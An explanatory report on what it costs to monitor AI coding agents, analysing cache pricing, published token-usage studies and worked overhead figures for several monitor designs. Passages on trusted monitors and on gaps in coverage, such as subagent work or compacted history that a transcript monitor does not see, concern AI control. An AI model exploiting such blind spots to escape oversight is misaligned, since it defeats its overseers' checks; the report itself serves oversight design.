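# The cost of monitoring every action of AI agents that read far more than they write

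## How agents are billed and what it means to monitor an action

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a file reader or a command line, reads the result, and repeats this until the task is done. Agents now edit code, run commands and send requests with little human supervision, and the companies that deploy them run automated checks, called monitors, on what they do. Many of these monitors are also language models. Agents read far more text than they write, and most of what they read is text they have read before. Both facts affect how much a monitor costs relative to the agent. The examples below come from coding agents, the source of most public data.

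### One task, nine calls

An agent's harness is the program that surrounds the model and runs its tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, facts about the user's machine and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, and each tool call is one action. For a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the call and its result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model.

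The agent has to resend the whole prompt with each call because the model keeps no memory between calls, according to the *Prompt caching* guide for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* shows how this adds up by simulating a session in which a user wants a login error fixed, with representative token counts for each step. A token is the unit of text a model processes, roughly four characters or three quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. The user's request takes 45 tokens and comes after 7,850 tokens of instructions, notes and tool names, most of which the user never sees.

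The table arranges that session as nine model calls, assuming one tool call at a time.

| Call | New material in the prompt | New tokens | Tokens sent before | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start-up content and the user's request | 7,895 | 0 | Request for the main login file |
| 2 | Contents of that file | 2,400 | 7,895 | Request for a second file |
| 3 | Second file and a project rule | 1,480 | 10,295 | Request for a third file |
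| 4 | Third file | 1,800 | 11,775 | Request for the test file |
| 5 | Test file and another rule | 1,890 | 13,575 | A search command |
| 6 | Search results | 600 | 15,465 | Explanation and fix (1,200 tokens) |
| 7 | The model's own fix and a formatter's note | 1,320 | 16,065 | A new test (600 tokens) |
| 8 | The new test and a formatter's note | 700 | 17,385 | Command to run the tests |
| 9 | Test results | 1,200 | 18,085 | Summary for the user (400 tokens) |

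Over the nine calls, the harness sends 129,825 tokens, of which only 19,285 are new, and the model writes 2,200. The count of written tokens is too low because the simulation omits hidden reasoning and the few dozen tokens in each file request, but no plausible correction would close the gap between what the model reads and what it writes.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, including both prompt and response. On recent Claude models it is a million. When a session gets too long, the harness compacts it, replacing the history with a much shorter summary. The agent can usually continue from the summary, but anyone who later checks what it did needs the original log.

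### Four prices

Providers charge for these tokens at four different rates. Fresh input is prompt text that the model processes for the first time. A cache write is the storing of processed prompt text for reuse, and a cache read is the reuse. Output is whatever the model writes, reasoning included. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page for developers gave these prices for the company's current models:

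| Model | Fresh input | Cache write (5 minutes) | Cache read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $5.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.125 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | $0.50 | $0.625 | $0.05 | $2.50 |

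*US dollars per million tokens.*

As a rule of thumb, a cache read costs a tenth of the fresh-input price. This still holds for Haiku 5.5 and most older Claude models, but the rate is lower at the top of the range, at 5% for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and 2.5% for Fable 5.2.

On Opus 5.5 the login fix would cost about 16 cents: 10 cents for cache writes, 2 for cache reads and 4 for output. Without caching it would cost 56 cents. With caching, old text makes up 85% of the tokens the model reads in this session but about 14% of the bill.

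An agent's invoice may show almost no fresh input even when it has read a lot of new text. When the harness caches each prompt up to its latest message, as Claude Code does, nearly all new text is billed as a cache write. The amount of new text an agent has read is therefore the sum of its fresh input and cache writes.

### Why a monitor cannot borrow the agent's cache

A language model computes intermediate results for every token in its prompt, and each token's results depend on all the tokens before it. OpenAI's cache stores these results, known as key-value states, rather than the text itself. If one word near the start changes, the results for everything after it change too, so the stored states can be reused only up to the first difference. Harness developers therefore have to be careful not to change earlier parts of the prompt. Bolin describes a bug in which Codex listed its tools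 in an inconsistent order, which prevented cache reuse. When the user switches to another folder mid-session, Codex now appends a note at the end of the prompt instead of correcting the line near the top.

Cached states also expire. Anthropic keeps them for five minutes by default, and each use restarts the five minutes at no charge. Writing a state that lasts an hour costs twice the fresh-input price. On OpenAI's recent models, states last at least 30 minutes, or at least 12 hours for 2.5 times the fresh-input price. Expiry can make safeguards more expensive. If an agent on the five-minute setting waits ten minutes for a person to approve a command, its operator pays to process its entire history again.

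The states are also that model's internal numbers, so another model can't use them. OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics* lists the same model and the same service tier among the conditions for reuse, and a Claude Code user who switches models mid-session pays for a full re-read even though the text is identical. The session also continues with a cold cache if a safety classifier flags a request and Claude Code automatically falls back to a different model.

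If Sonnet 5.5 monitors the login fix by reading the final 19,285-token prompt once, the read costs 3.9 cents at the fresh-input price. The Opus 5.5 agent can re-read the same text from its own cache for 0.4 cents, so the monitor's read costs ten times as much even though its list price is half the agent's. Haiku 5.5 is the exception. Its price for fresh text is lower than Opus 5.5's price for cached text, so it could read the prompt for 0.2 cents, but that advantage disappears once prompts pass 100,000 tokens.

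A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent could in principle use the agent's cache. Its prompt would have to repeat the agent's prompt exactly, with the same tools and settings, and add the monitoring instructions at the end. Claude Code already does this for compaction, where the instruction to summarize follows an unchanged copy of the conversation. The drawback is that the model would be judging itself, so someone who suspects it of deception would have little reason to trust the monitor.

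### New reading and re-reading

An agent is read-heavy if its ratio of input to output is high. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that input drives the cost of coding agents even with caching on. But the ratio counts both reading new material and re-reading old context, and the amount of re-reading depends mostly on how long the session runs.

Alderson's *Watch out for cache read costs* describes a longer, hypothetical session that starts with 60,000 tokens of context and adds 5,000 tokens of tool results and 500 tokens of the model's own writing each turn. After 100 turns, the agent has taken in about 605,000 tokens of new material and re-read 32.6 million. Its ratio of input to output is over 600 to 1, against about 59 to 1 for the login fix. If one counts only new material, the ratios are much closer, at about 12 to 1 for the longer session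 and 9 to 1 for the login fix.

The re-reading grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, because each turn adds to a history that every later turn reads again. Caching makes each re-read cheap but does not reduce their number. Alderson put cache reads at 76% of the bill for the 100-turn session on the older Claude Opus 5. The share is still 62% at Opus 5.5's prices.

So the headline ratio is a poor guide to the cost of monitoring. A monitor that reads each piece of text once is billed for the 605,000 tokens, not the 32.6 million. A monitor that re-reads the whole history before every action is billed for the repeated reading, just as the agent is.

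### The choices that define a monitor

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a monitor by its view (what it reads), its cadence (how often it runs) and the model that does the scoring. A monitor's cost is the number of tokens it reads times the input price, plus the number it writes times the output price, summed over every run. If it gives several verdicts per check and averages them, as some in that benchmark do, the output cost is multiplied by the number of verdicts.

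A monitor can be shown as little as one command or as much as the full transcript, the record of everything the user, the agent and the tools produced. In the login task, the edit that fixes the bug is 400 tokens long, while the prompt behind it is about 16,000. Showing the monitor less text costs less, but may leave out whatever would make the action look suspicious. Even the main transcript can be incomplete. Later in Anthropic's simulated session, the agent hands some research to a subagent, a second agent with its own context. The subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result, and a monitor on the main transcript would see only that result.

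How often a monitor runs matters as much as what it is shown. Reading the login transcript once at the end takes just under 20,000 tokens. Reading everything so far before each of the eight actions takes more than 110,000, although most of those would be billed at a discount if the monitor cached what it had already read.

The remaining choice is whether the monitor can block actions. A blocking check has to finish before the action runs, so the agent waits for it. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026) describes Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review, in which a separate model approves or blocks actions in place of a human. Someone also has to decide whether the model continues or halts when the check itself breaks. *Undercurrent* (2026), a system for running monitors inside live models, lets operators make that choice.

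After-the-fact review checks the logs of actions that have already run. It cannot prevent the first bad action, but it adds no delay and can wait for cheaper computing time. Anthropic, for example, halves its prices for work that customers submit in batches. Such review requires someone to keep the logs. For its Fable models, Anthropic retains data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

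As for what does the scoring, four terms recur in the literature.

A probe is a very small classifier that takes as input the agent model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, uses activations from a layer in the middle of the model. The model has already computed these, so the probe adds very little computation.

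A classifier is a separate model that sorts text or actions into allowed and not allowed. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) calls such classifiers "guard models" and compares them with probes and general language models.

A reviewer model is a general language model prompted to judge an action or a transcript. It needs no special training and can give reasons for its verdict, but its operator pays for every token it reads and writes.

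A trusted model is a reviewer, often older or weaker than the agent, that its overseers judge unlikely to deceive them. The idea comes from AI control, the study of how to deploy an agent safely even if it tries to cause harm.

A trusted model is useful as a monitor because it is not the agent's model, but this also means it can't reuse the agent's cache and has to process everything it reads from scratch.

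### Monitoring overhead

Monitoring overhead is spending on monitors divided by the agent's own model spending. If an agent costs $10 to run and its monitors cost $2, the overhead is 20%. The monitors' share of the combined bill is overhead / (1 + overhead), here $2 out of $12, or about 17%. The two figures are nearly the same when overhead is small, but the gap widens as overhead grows. At 100% overhead, monitors account for half the combined bill, and at 300%, three quarters. Neither figure includes the time people spend reading alerts or the cost of delays.

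Researchers sometimes measure overhead in computation instead of money, as in *The Agent Knew* (2026), where a reasoning monitor takes at least four times the computation of the agent's own turn. The two measures can differ because list prices are not exactly proportional to the computation used.

Monitoring overhead, measured as a percentage of the agent's cost, also rises when the agent gets cheaper to run. Alderson's 100-turn session costs $21.34 on Opus 5 and would cost about $10.55 on Opus 5.5, mostly because cache reads are cheaper. A monitor that costs a flat $2 per session would add 9% to the session's cost on Opus 5 and 19% on Opus 5.5.

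## What agents spend their tokens on

The login fix and Alderson's 100-turn session are made-up examples, but researchers and companies have published token counts from real use, nearly all of it coding. In each of the coding datasets below, cached text makes up most of what the agent processes. The number of tokens read per token written varies far more, from about 10 in one account to 760 in another.

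### Coding agents in everyday use

The largest sample comes from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, analyzed 13.5 million agent sessions from 3.2 million users in the United States during the first week of June 2026. The researchers used logs of token counts, timings and tool names, without seeing prompts or code. The median model call had a prompt of 68,000 tokens, 63,000 of them cached, and produced 247 tokens of output. For ordinary text traffic, they cite earlier medians of 750 input tokens and 105 output tokens.

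The output figure is too low because the logs leave out reasoning tokens. The paper's output totals are also inconsistent by about a factor of ten, so the per-call medians are more reliable.

About half of the average Copilot prompt is conversation history. Messages to and from tools make up another 28%, standing instructions 14%, and repository notes and other context the rest. Reading files is the most common action, at 35% of tool calls, followed by running commands at 17%.

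Copilot's cache works best when nobody interrupts the agent. In these logs, a turn is one user message and everything the agent does before it hands back control. The hit rate, or the share of the prompt that comes from the cache, averages 45% on the first call of a turn, 86% on the second and 92% to 94% from the third on, for an overall average of about 90%. If the user sends the next message within two minutes, the median hit rate is still 95% or more. After two to ten minutes it is about 70%, and after longer pauses it is close to zero. Across all pauses, the first call of the new turn averages 55%. If the session switched to a different model during the pause, the average is 8%.

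SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, found a similar result in 665,453 model calls from publicly shared Claude and Codex traces. The cache supplied 97.8% of prompt tokens in calls that followed a tool result, 83.2% in calls that followed a user message, and 95.6% overall. The 83.2% is not directly comparable with Copilot's 55% because TraceLab pools all tokens, which gives long prompts more weight, while Liu and colleagues appear to average over calls.

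These pauses are expensive. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined a day of production traffic that included 35,037 coding-agent sessions, on a service that keeps cached text for five minutes. The cache expired at least once in 59.4% of the sessions. Reprocessing the lost text made up 55.9% of all cache writes and 31.5% of the total cost at Claude Opus 4.6 prices. Because cache writes include this reprocessed text, fresh input plus cache writes is an upper limit on how much new text an agent has read, and in sessions with long pauses the true figure may be much lower.

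Compacting the history into a summary also empties most of the cache. The 7.8% of Copilot sessions that go through compaction account for 44% of all tokens. The median compaction removes 73% of the prompt and lowers the cache hit rate on the next call by 66 percentage points. In the traffic that Chang and colleagues studied, writing the summary took an average of 176,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens. Other housekeeping calls, including safety guardrails that vet actions and checks for endless loops, used only 6.5 million input tokens across all 35,037 sessions, or fewer than 200 per session.

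### Three full breakdowns

Two studies of single developers give exact counts for all four types of billed tokens. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, analyzed one engineer's use of Claude Code from 9 June to 18 August 2026. The 42 sessions used 992.5 million tokens, of which 94.75% were cache reads, 4.87% cache writes, 0.36% output and 0.02% fresh input.

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) follows a developer at the Taiwanese electronics company Pegatron. For 28 days from 11 May 2026, the developer used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, partly in unattended sessions that ran around the clock. The agent made 31,901 requests with an average prompt of about 480,000 tokens, and 99.3% of the input came from the cache. The developer used 15 times as many tokens in those four weeks as the other engineer used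 in ten. For the next 28 days, the developer used Opencode, an open-source agent, with GLM models on the company's own hardware, with a cache hit rate of 86.4%.

The third breakdown covers many more people in less detail. Gergely reported in *The Pulse* that, in aggregate figures from the AI code editor company Cursor, 90% of tokens were cache reads, 7% were fresh input, 2.5% were cache writes and 0.6% were output. These shares mostly describe heavy users, because the most engaged tenth of users consumed nearly two thirds of all tokens in a separate four-week sample from Cursor.

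Production data can't show how much the cost of one task varies, because hardly anyone gives an agent the same task twice. To measure this, Bai and colleagues had eight models attempt each problem four times in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub, using the open-source agent OpenHands. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Spending more did not reliably improve accuracy, which peaked at intermediate cost. In expensive runs, the agents often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

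The same study found that an agent's coding task took, on average, about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code and about 3,500 times as many as a code-reasoning question answered in one go. Most of the extra tokens were input, and the ratio of input to output was also much higher for agents than for chat or reasoning.

### Why the ratios run from 10:1 to 760:1

The table gives each coding profile's ratio of input to output twice, first with all input and then without cache reads.

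| Source | Agent | Share of input from cache | All input per output token | Input without cache reads per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GitHub Copilot | about 90% | 275 | 20 |
| Vartziotis and colleagues | Claude Code | 95% | 273 | 13 |
| Peng and colleagues | Claude Code | 99.3% | 760 | 5 |
| Peng and colleagues | Opencode | 86.4% | 178 | 24 |
| Gergely | Cursor | 90% | about 165 | 16 |

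*The Copilot ratios use per-call medians and leave out reasoning tokens. The others use totals.*

Most of the spread in the ratio of tokens read to tokens written comes from whether cache reads are counted. Gergely's article describes Cursor's usage as 10 tokens read for each one written, but its own breakdown gives about 165 to 1 when cache reads are included. The choice also changes how the agents rank, and Claude Code at Pegatron has the highest ratio in the table by one count and the lowest by the other.

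Benchmarks also count input tokens differently, so the input figures from *NatureBench* (2026) and *MExAS* (2026) are not directly comparable. *NatureBench*, which tests whether coding agents can match published scientific results, reports input as the sum of fresh input, cache reads and cache writes. *MExAS*, a benchmark of exhaustive search, separates cached input from new input and compares only new input and output with the size of the text collection.

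The word "output" is also ambiguous. A test log is the output of a tool, but the agent's model reads it, so the provider bills it as input. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) attributes most inflated claims about token savings to confusion between the raw text a tool produces, the part of it that reaches the model, and the text the model generates.

Logs can also omit work. When Claude Code hands a task to a subagent and waits for the result, the main session's log records only the subagent's final model call. Vartziotis and colleagues recovered the full records for 106 such tasks and found ten times as many tokens as the main log showed. Counting these tokens raises delegated work from 0.6% of the engineer's tokens to at least 6.4%. The headline shares they report cover only the main session.

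Session length explains much of what remains. In the engineer's longer sessions, the agent read an average of 70,000 cached tokens per call in the first tenth of the session and 372,000 in the last, while its output per call stayed about the same. Within a single task, cache reads per call grew only 1.4-fold, so most of what the agent re-read was left over from earlier tasks. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting every task in a new session would have cut cache reads by 76%. This is an upper limit because the agent would have had to look up some of the lost information again.

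Long prompts also explain the 760:1 ratio of input to output tokens at Pegatron. Claude Code wrote about 630 tokens per request there, more than Copilot's median of 247, but its prompts were seven times as long as Copilot's.

The design of the agent and its tools also affects the ratio, though its effect is harder to isolate. The Pegatron developer's switch to Opencode lowered the overall ratio from 760 to 178, but it changed the model, the harness and the hardware at once. Claude Code also wrote four times as many tokens for a similar volume of code, which Peng and colleagues attribute to long reasoning and repeated rewriting of whole files. A wordy agent looks less read-heavy because its extra output lowers the ratio. Tool results also vary in length. In the Copilot data, a successful build returns about 60 tokens, while a failed one often returns seven or eight times as many.

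### From token shares to cost shares

To turn a token profile into a cost profile, multiply each class's share of tokens by its price and divide by the sum. At the prices of Claude Opus 4.8 ($5 per million tokens for fresh input, $6.25 for cache writes, $0.50 for cache reads and $25 for output), a million tokens of the engineer's mix would cost:

- cache reads: 0.9475 × $0.50 = $0.474
- cache writes: 0.0487 × $6.25 = $0.304
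- output: 0.00365 × $25 = $0.091
- fresh input: 0.00017 × $5 = $0.001

Cache reads make up 54% of the 87-cent total. The next table gives the same breakdown for both single-developer profiles, at the prices of Opus 4.8 and the current Opus 5.5. The engineer used a mix of models, so the table shows what the engineer's tokens would have cost on Opus alone.

| Token class | Engineer: tokens | Engineer: cost, Opus 4.8 | Engineer: cost, Opus 5.5 | Pegatron: tokens | Pegatron: cost, Opus 4.8 | Pegatron: cost, Opus 5.5 |
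|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 94.75% | 54.5% | 37.4% | 99.16% | 86.5% | 76.2% |
| Cache writes | 4.87% | 35.0% | 48.0% | 0.70% | 7.7% | 13.5% |
| Output | 0.36% | 10.5% | 14.4% | 0.13% | 5.7% | 10.1% |
| Fresh input | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

*Cache writes at the five-minute rate.*

Cache reads, the cheapest class of token, accounted for $7,601 of the $8,785 bill at Pegatron. Without caching, the same tokens would have cost $77,059. At Opus 5.5's prices, the $8,785 bill would fall to about $3,990, and cache reads would still make up three quarters of it.

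Cache reads are the largest item in the engineer's token costs at Opus 4.8's prices, but cache writes overtake them at Opus 5.5's. Writing a token to the cache costs 12.5 times as much as reading one on Opus 4.8, 25 times as much on Opus 5.5 and 50 times as much on Claude Fable 5.2. Reads cost more in total only if the agent reads more than that many cached tokens for each one it writes. The engineer's agent read about 19, which is between the ratios for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5. The agent at Pegatron read 141, so reads would cost more than writes on all three models.

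An output token costs 50 times as much as a cached token read on Opus 4.8 and 100 times as much on Opus 5.5. The engineer's agent read 260 cached tokens for each token it wrote, and the Pegatron agent read 754, so both spent more on re-reading than on writing.

Gergely's article puts input at close to 70% of the cost of coding agents, but that figure probably leaves out cache reads. Using Cursor's token shares and Opus 4.7's prices, which are the same as Opus 4.8's, fresh input comes to exactly 70% of the combined cost of fresh input and output. Adding both kinds of cached token raises input's share to 86%, with cache reads the largest item at about 41%. This is only an approximation, because Cursor's customers use many models.

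Bai and colleagues found that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the work, cache reads were the largest cost in every phase of a task, from setup to final checks. The cost of individual calls spiked when the agent added new material by opening a file, running tests or writing a long script. The paper's cost formula appears to count newly cached text twice, once as non-cached input and once as cache creation. If so, cache reads make up a larger share of the true cost than reported.

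Companies that use Copilot can now use their own token breakdown instead of relying on someone else's. Since August 2026, Copilot's usage reports have listed input, output, cache read and cache write tokens for each model, according to GitHub's *Per-model token breakdown in the usage report* (2026).

### What a cache read costs the provider

List prices are a poor guide to how much computation re-reading takes. Even when the earlier text is cached, the model has to relate each new token to everything before it, a step called attention. Chang and colleagues give the remaining attention work for a prompt with *C* cached and *U* new tokens as roughly proportional to *U* × (*C* + *U*). By that formula, 1,000 new tokens require about 14 times as much attention work after 150,000 cached tokens as after 10,000. The model also has to attend to the whole context for each token it writes.

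Long contexts also slow down other customers' requests, because a server processes many at once. In one experiment by Chang and colleagues, a short request took 38% longer per output token when the server handled it alongside one request with a 128,000-token context. The stored states also take up memory, up to 11 gigabytes for one Claude Code session running on a large DeepSeek model.

Vartziotis and colleagues estimated the energy used by their engineer's ten weeks of work. The total would be 36.8 kilowatt-hours if re-reading cached text took no energy, 248 counting the attention computation it requires, and 456 if all of it were processed from scratch each time. By this estimate, caching saves about 46% of the energy. At list prices, it cuts the bill for the same tokens by 83% on Opus 4.8 and 88% on Opus 5.5. For a typical call, re-reading cached text takes more than a quarter of the energy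 of processing it afresh, but is billed at a tenth of the fresh-input price or less.

The size of this gap is very uncertain. The researchers had no access to Anthropic's hardware and had to guess the size of its models. Their formula had been tested only on uncached requests of 500 tokens in and 500 out. About 90% of the estimate comes from the formula's attention term, which is its least certain part. The researchers think their figures are at or near the high end of what is plausible. Assuming that moving data in memory takes less energy cuts the total by two thirds.

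Energy is also only one of a provider's costs. The estimate leaves out hardware purchases, profit margins, and the storage of cached text between calls. Still, the formula and the slowdown experiment both show that re-reading takes real computing capacity. If re-reading takes more computation than its price suggests, a monitor that reads mostly fresh text adds proportionally less to the computation than to the bill.

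### Research, browser and customer-service agents

Coding agents' prompts are unusually easy to cache because the agents mostly add text to the end and leave the rest unchanged. Chang and colleagues ran ten kinds of agent on benchmark tasks, and cache hit rates ranged from as high as 99% for Claude Code to 1% or lower for a research agent that searches the web and writes reports. The research agent fetches, reorders and restructures its material at each step, so its prompts rarely begin with the same text. It has to process nearly all its input afresh, so a cost profile based on coding agents would be badly wrong for it.

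Prompt design makes a large difference to cache hit rates, even among agents that do similar work. *Agentic High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Hypothesis- and Evidence-Guided Search* (2026) compared four methods in which a language model helps search for the best settings of a complex system. Over 320 runs, the method that kept repeating its context had a hit rate of 94.0%, compared with 16.4%, 27.3% and 36.2% for the other three. That method made fewer requests but used the most tokens, so its rank on cost would depend on the discount for cached text.

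A browser agent's token use depends heavily on how the page is presented to it. Chang and colleagues gave one agent either a compact outline of each page or the outline plus the page's full code and a screenshot. The second setup used 4.8 times as many input tokens per step. Agents that operate a computer through its screen can still reuse a lot of text. In *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026), most of the input in the baseline runs with Qwen, Alibaba's model, came from the cache.

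Tokens are a small share of some agents' costs. The benchmark by Chang and colleagues includes a machine-learning research agent, and renting computers for its experiments made up over 99% of its estimated cost. A monitor for an agent like this could cost as much as the agent's own model and still barely affect the total budget.

Outside coding, most of this evidence comes from benchmarks. Chang and colleagues also had production traces from a search assistant (141,376 sessions) and an office assistant (2,386 sessions), but they broke down token costs only for the coding agent. None of these studies includes customer-service agents. These agents probably have shorter histories and a long, fixed set of company policies at the start of the prompt, which would be easy to cache. But they also wait for a person after almost every message, and coding agents lose their cache during such waits. Without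 published token counts, it is hard to say which effect is larger.

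## Calculating the cost of a monitor from an agent's token profile

Token counts and prices are enough to estimate what a monitor adds to an agent's bill. The calculations below all use the same hypothetical session, with round numbers. The agent starts with a 20,000-token prompt and takes 100 actions, one per turn. Each turn, it writes 300 tokens, including a 150-token tool call, and receives 1,500 tokens of tool results.

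Prices per million tokens are $5 for fresh input, $6.25 for cache writes, $0.50 for cache reads and $25 for output. These match the list prices for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card from 31 August.

### The agent's bill

The agent's cost is the sum of four products:

agent cost = (fresh input × fresh price) + (cache writes × write price) + (cache reads × read price) + (output × output price)

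Bai and colleagues use the same four terms for Claude models. Each token is counted in only one term, and here all new text counts as a cache write. Their formula for GPT-5 has no cache-write term because OpenAI did not charge separately for storage on that model.

The token counts follow from the way the prompt grows. Call *P* the starting prompt, *g* the tokens that each turn adds and *N* the number of actions. The agent's first call sends *P* tokens, its second *P* + *g*, and its last *P* + (*N* − 1) × *g*. Together they come to:

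tokens sent = *N* × *P* + *g* × *N* × (*N* − 1) / 2

Here *g* is 1,800, the 1,500 tokens of tool results plus the agent's own 300. The agent therefore sends 100 × 20,000 + 1,800 × 4,950 = 10,910,000 tokens. Only 198,200 of them are new (the starting prompt and 99 additions of 1,800), and the other 10,711,800 come from the cache. The bill is:

- cache reads: 10,711,800 tokens at $0.50 per million = $5.36
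- cache writes: 198,200 tokens at $6.25 per million = $1.24
- output: 30,000 tokens at $25 per million = $0.75

The total is just under $7.35, of which 73% is cache reads, 17% cache writes and 10% output. This excludes a closing call to report back to the user, which would add about 12 cents. The same formulas reproduce the $21.34 that Alderson calculated for his 100-turn session.

The session reads 364 tokens for each one it writes, or about 7 excluding cache reads, so it falls within the range of the measured coding profiles. Cache reads make up 73% of its cost, which is a little high. In *Two Meters*, the developer paddo (2026) priced 8,002 turns of Claude Code on Claude Fable 5 at list rates and put cache reads at 67% of the cost. Fable 5 cost exactly twice as much as Opus 5 in every category, so the two shares can be compared directly.

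A price cut gives another rough check on how much of an agent's bill goes to cache reads. In September 2026 Anthropic set the cache-read price 75% lower for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 and kept the other prices the same. The Free Press Journal reported savings of roughly 25% on typical workloads and up to 45% on heavily agentic ones. If the cut accounts for all of the savings, cache reads had made up about a third of a typical bill and up to 60% of a heavily agentic one.

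### Where the square comes from

The second term in the count of tokens sent makes re-reading grow with the square of the number of actions. Bolin notes that cache hits make the work of running the model linear. The bill still grows with the square, because the provider charges for every cached token each time the agent reuses it.

exe.dev's *Expensively Quadratic*, from the company that makes the coding agent Shelley, traces this through one ordinary coding conversation that cost $12.93. Cache reads reached half of the running cost when the conversation was only 27,500 tokens long, and 87% by the end. The article also makes a useful correction to the idea of a squared cost: what matters is the number of tokens times the number of calls. Two sessions that both reach 100,000 tokens can have very different bills if one got there in 20 calls and the other in 200.

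The same goes for a monitor, whose cost is:

monitor cost = the sum, over all checks, of (fresh tokens × fresh price) + (cache writes × write price) + (cache reads × read price) + (verdict tokens × output price)

If the monitor reads the growing transcript at each action, both the number of checks and the length of each check increase with the session, so the cost rises with the square of the number of actions. If it reads the transcript once at the end, it makes one check of *P* + *N* × *g* tokens, and the cost rises linearly. Doubling the session to 200 actions raises the cost of a single pass from $1.00 to $1.90, and the cost of reading the whole transcript so far at every action, with no cache, from $54.70 to $199.40.

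### Four monitors on one session

Suppose first that the monitor runs on a model with the same prices as the agent's.

If the monitor checks the full transcript before every action without a cache, each check covers everything the agent has read so far plus the 300 tokens the agent has just written. Over 100 checks, the monitor reads 10,940,000 tokens, which cost $54.70 at the fresh-input price, or 745% of the agent's bill.

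*Full transcript at every action, with the monitor's own cache.* The monitor can't use the agent's cache, but it can build one. Writing 198,500 tokens to the cache costs $1.24, and reading the other 10,741,500 from it costs $5.37. The total of $6.61 is 90% of the agent's bill, because the monitor in effect repeats the agent's reading but generates much less output.

*Policy and tool calls only.* This monitor reads a 5,000-token policy and every tool call so far, at 150 tokens each, but not tool results or the agent's explanations. Its prompt grows from 5,150 tokens to 20,000. With caching, it writes 20,000 tokens to the cache for 12.5 cents and reads 1,237,500 from it for 62 cents, for a total of 74 cents, or 10%.

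A monitor that reads the full transcript once, after the agent finishes, reads 200,000 tokens. This costs $1.00, or 14% of the agent's own cost. The tokens are billed at the uncached price because caching costs extra and saves money only if the text is read again.

| Monitor | Cost | Overhead | Share of combined bill | Overhead at a fifth of the price | Share of combined bill at a fifth of the price |
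|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript at every action, no cache | $54.70 | 745% | 88% | 149% | 60% |
| Full transcript at every action, own cache | $6.61 | 90% | 47% | 18% | 15% |
| Policy and tool calls at every action, own cache | $0.74 | 10% | 9% | 2% | 2% |
| Full transcript once, at the end | $1.00 | 14% | 12% | 3% | 3% |

*The figures leave out verdicts. One-word verdicts would add less than a tenth of a percentage point.*

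Heavy reading by the agent raises the relative cost of a monitor that re-reads everything and lowers that of a monitor that reads only the agent's actions. The first repeats the agent's largest expense, at ten times the agent's price per repeated token if the monitor has no cache. The second skips nearly all of that text, so its cost is small compared with the agent's, which still includes all the reading.

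The last two columns describe a real pairing: on Anthropic's August rate card, Claude Haiku 4.5 cost a fifth as much as Opus 5 in all four categories. But the card lists Haiku 4.5 only for contexts of up to 200,000 tokens, and the finished transcript is exactly that long, which leaves no room for instructions or a verdict. An operator would have to split the transcript or drop part of it. Older trusted models will probably often have this problem.

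A cheaper model isn't always cheaper in every token category. Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much as Claude Fable 5.2 for fresh input, cache writes and output, but both charge $0.20 per million tokens for cache reads. If a Fable 5.2 agent has a monitor that re-reads the full transcript from the monitor's own cache, moving the monitor from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 lowers its overhead from 78% to 59%, a reduction of about a quarter.

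### Longer and shorter sessions

The ranking of the monitors depends on how long the agent works. The next table changes only the number of actions.

| Monitor | 25 actions | 100 actions | 400 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent's own bill* | *$1.07* | *$7.34* | *$83.06* |
| Full transcript at every action, no cache | 489% | 745% | 914% |
| Full transcript at every action, own cache | 83% | 90% | 96% |
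| Policy and tool calls at every action, own cache | 13% | 10% | 9% |
| Full transcript once, at the end | 30% | 14% | 4% |

As the session lengthens, each overhead approaches a limit. Without a cache, the limit is the fresh price divided by the cache-read price, which is 10 here, or 1,000%. With a cache, it is 100%. For the monitor that reads only tool calls, it is the ratio of the two growth rates, 150 / 1,800, or about 8%. The single pass's overhead approaches zero, because its cost grows linearly with session length while the agent's grows quadratically.

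A real agent rarely follows these curves for long, because its harness compacts the history. Suppose the harness replaces everything after the starting prompt with a 5,000-token summary every 100 actions. The 400-action session then costs about $31 instead of $83, including writing the summaries. A single pass over the complete log costs about 12% of that $31, three times the share in the table.

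Compaction is worse for a monitor that reads the whole history. If the monitor keeps re-reading the full log from its cache while the agent works from summaries, the monitor still costs about $80 but the agent costs less, so the overhead rises to about 260%. The operator could compact the monitor's history too, but the monitor would then have to judge actions without whatever the summary left out.

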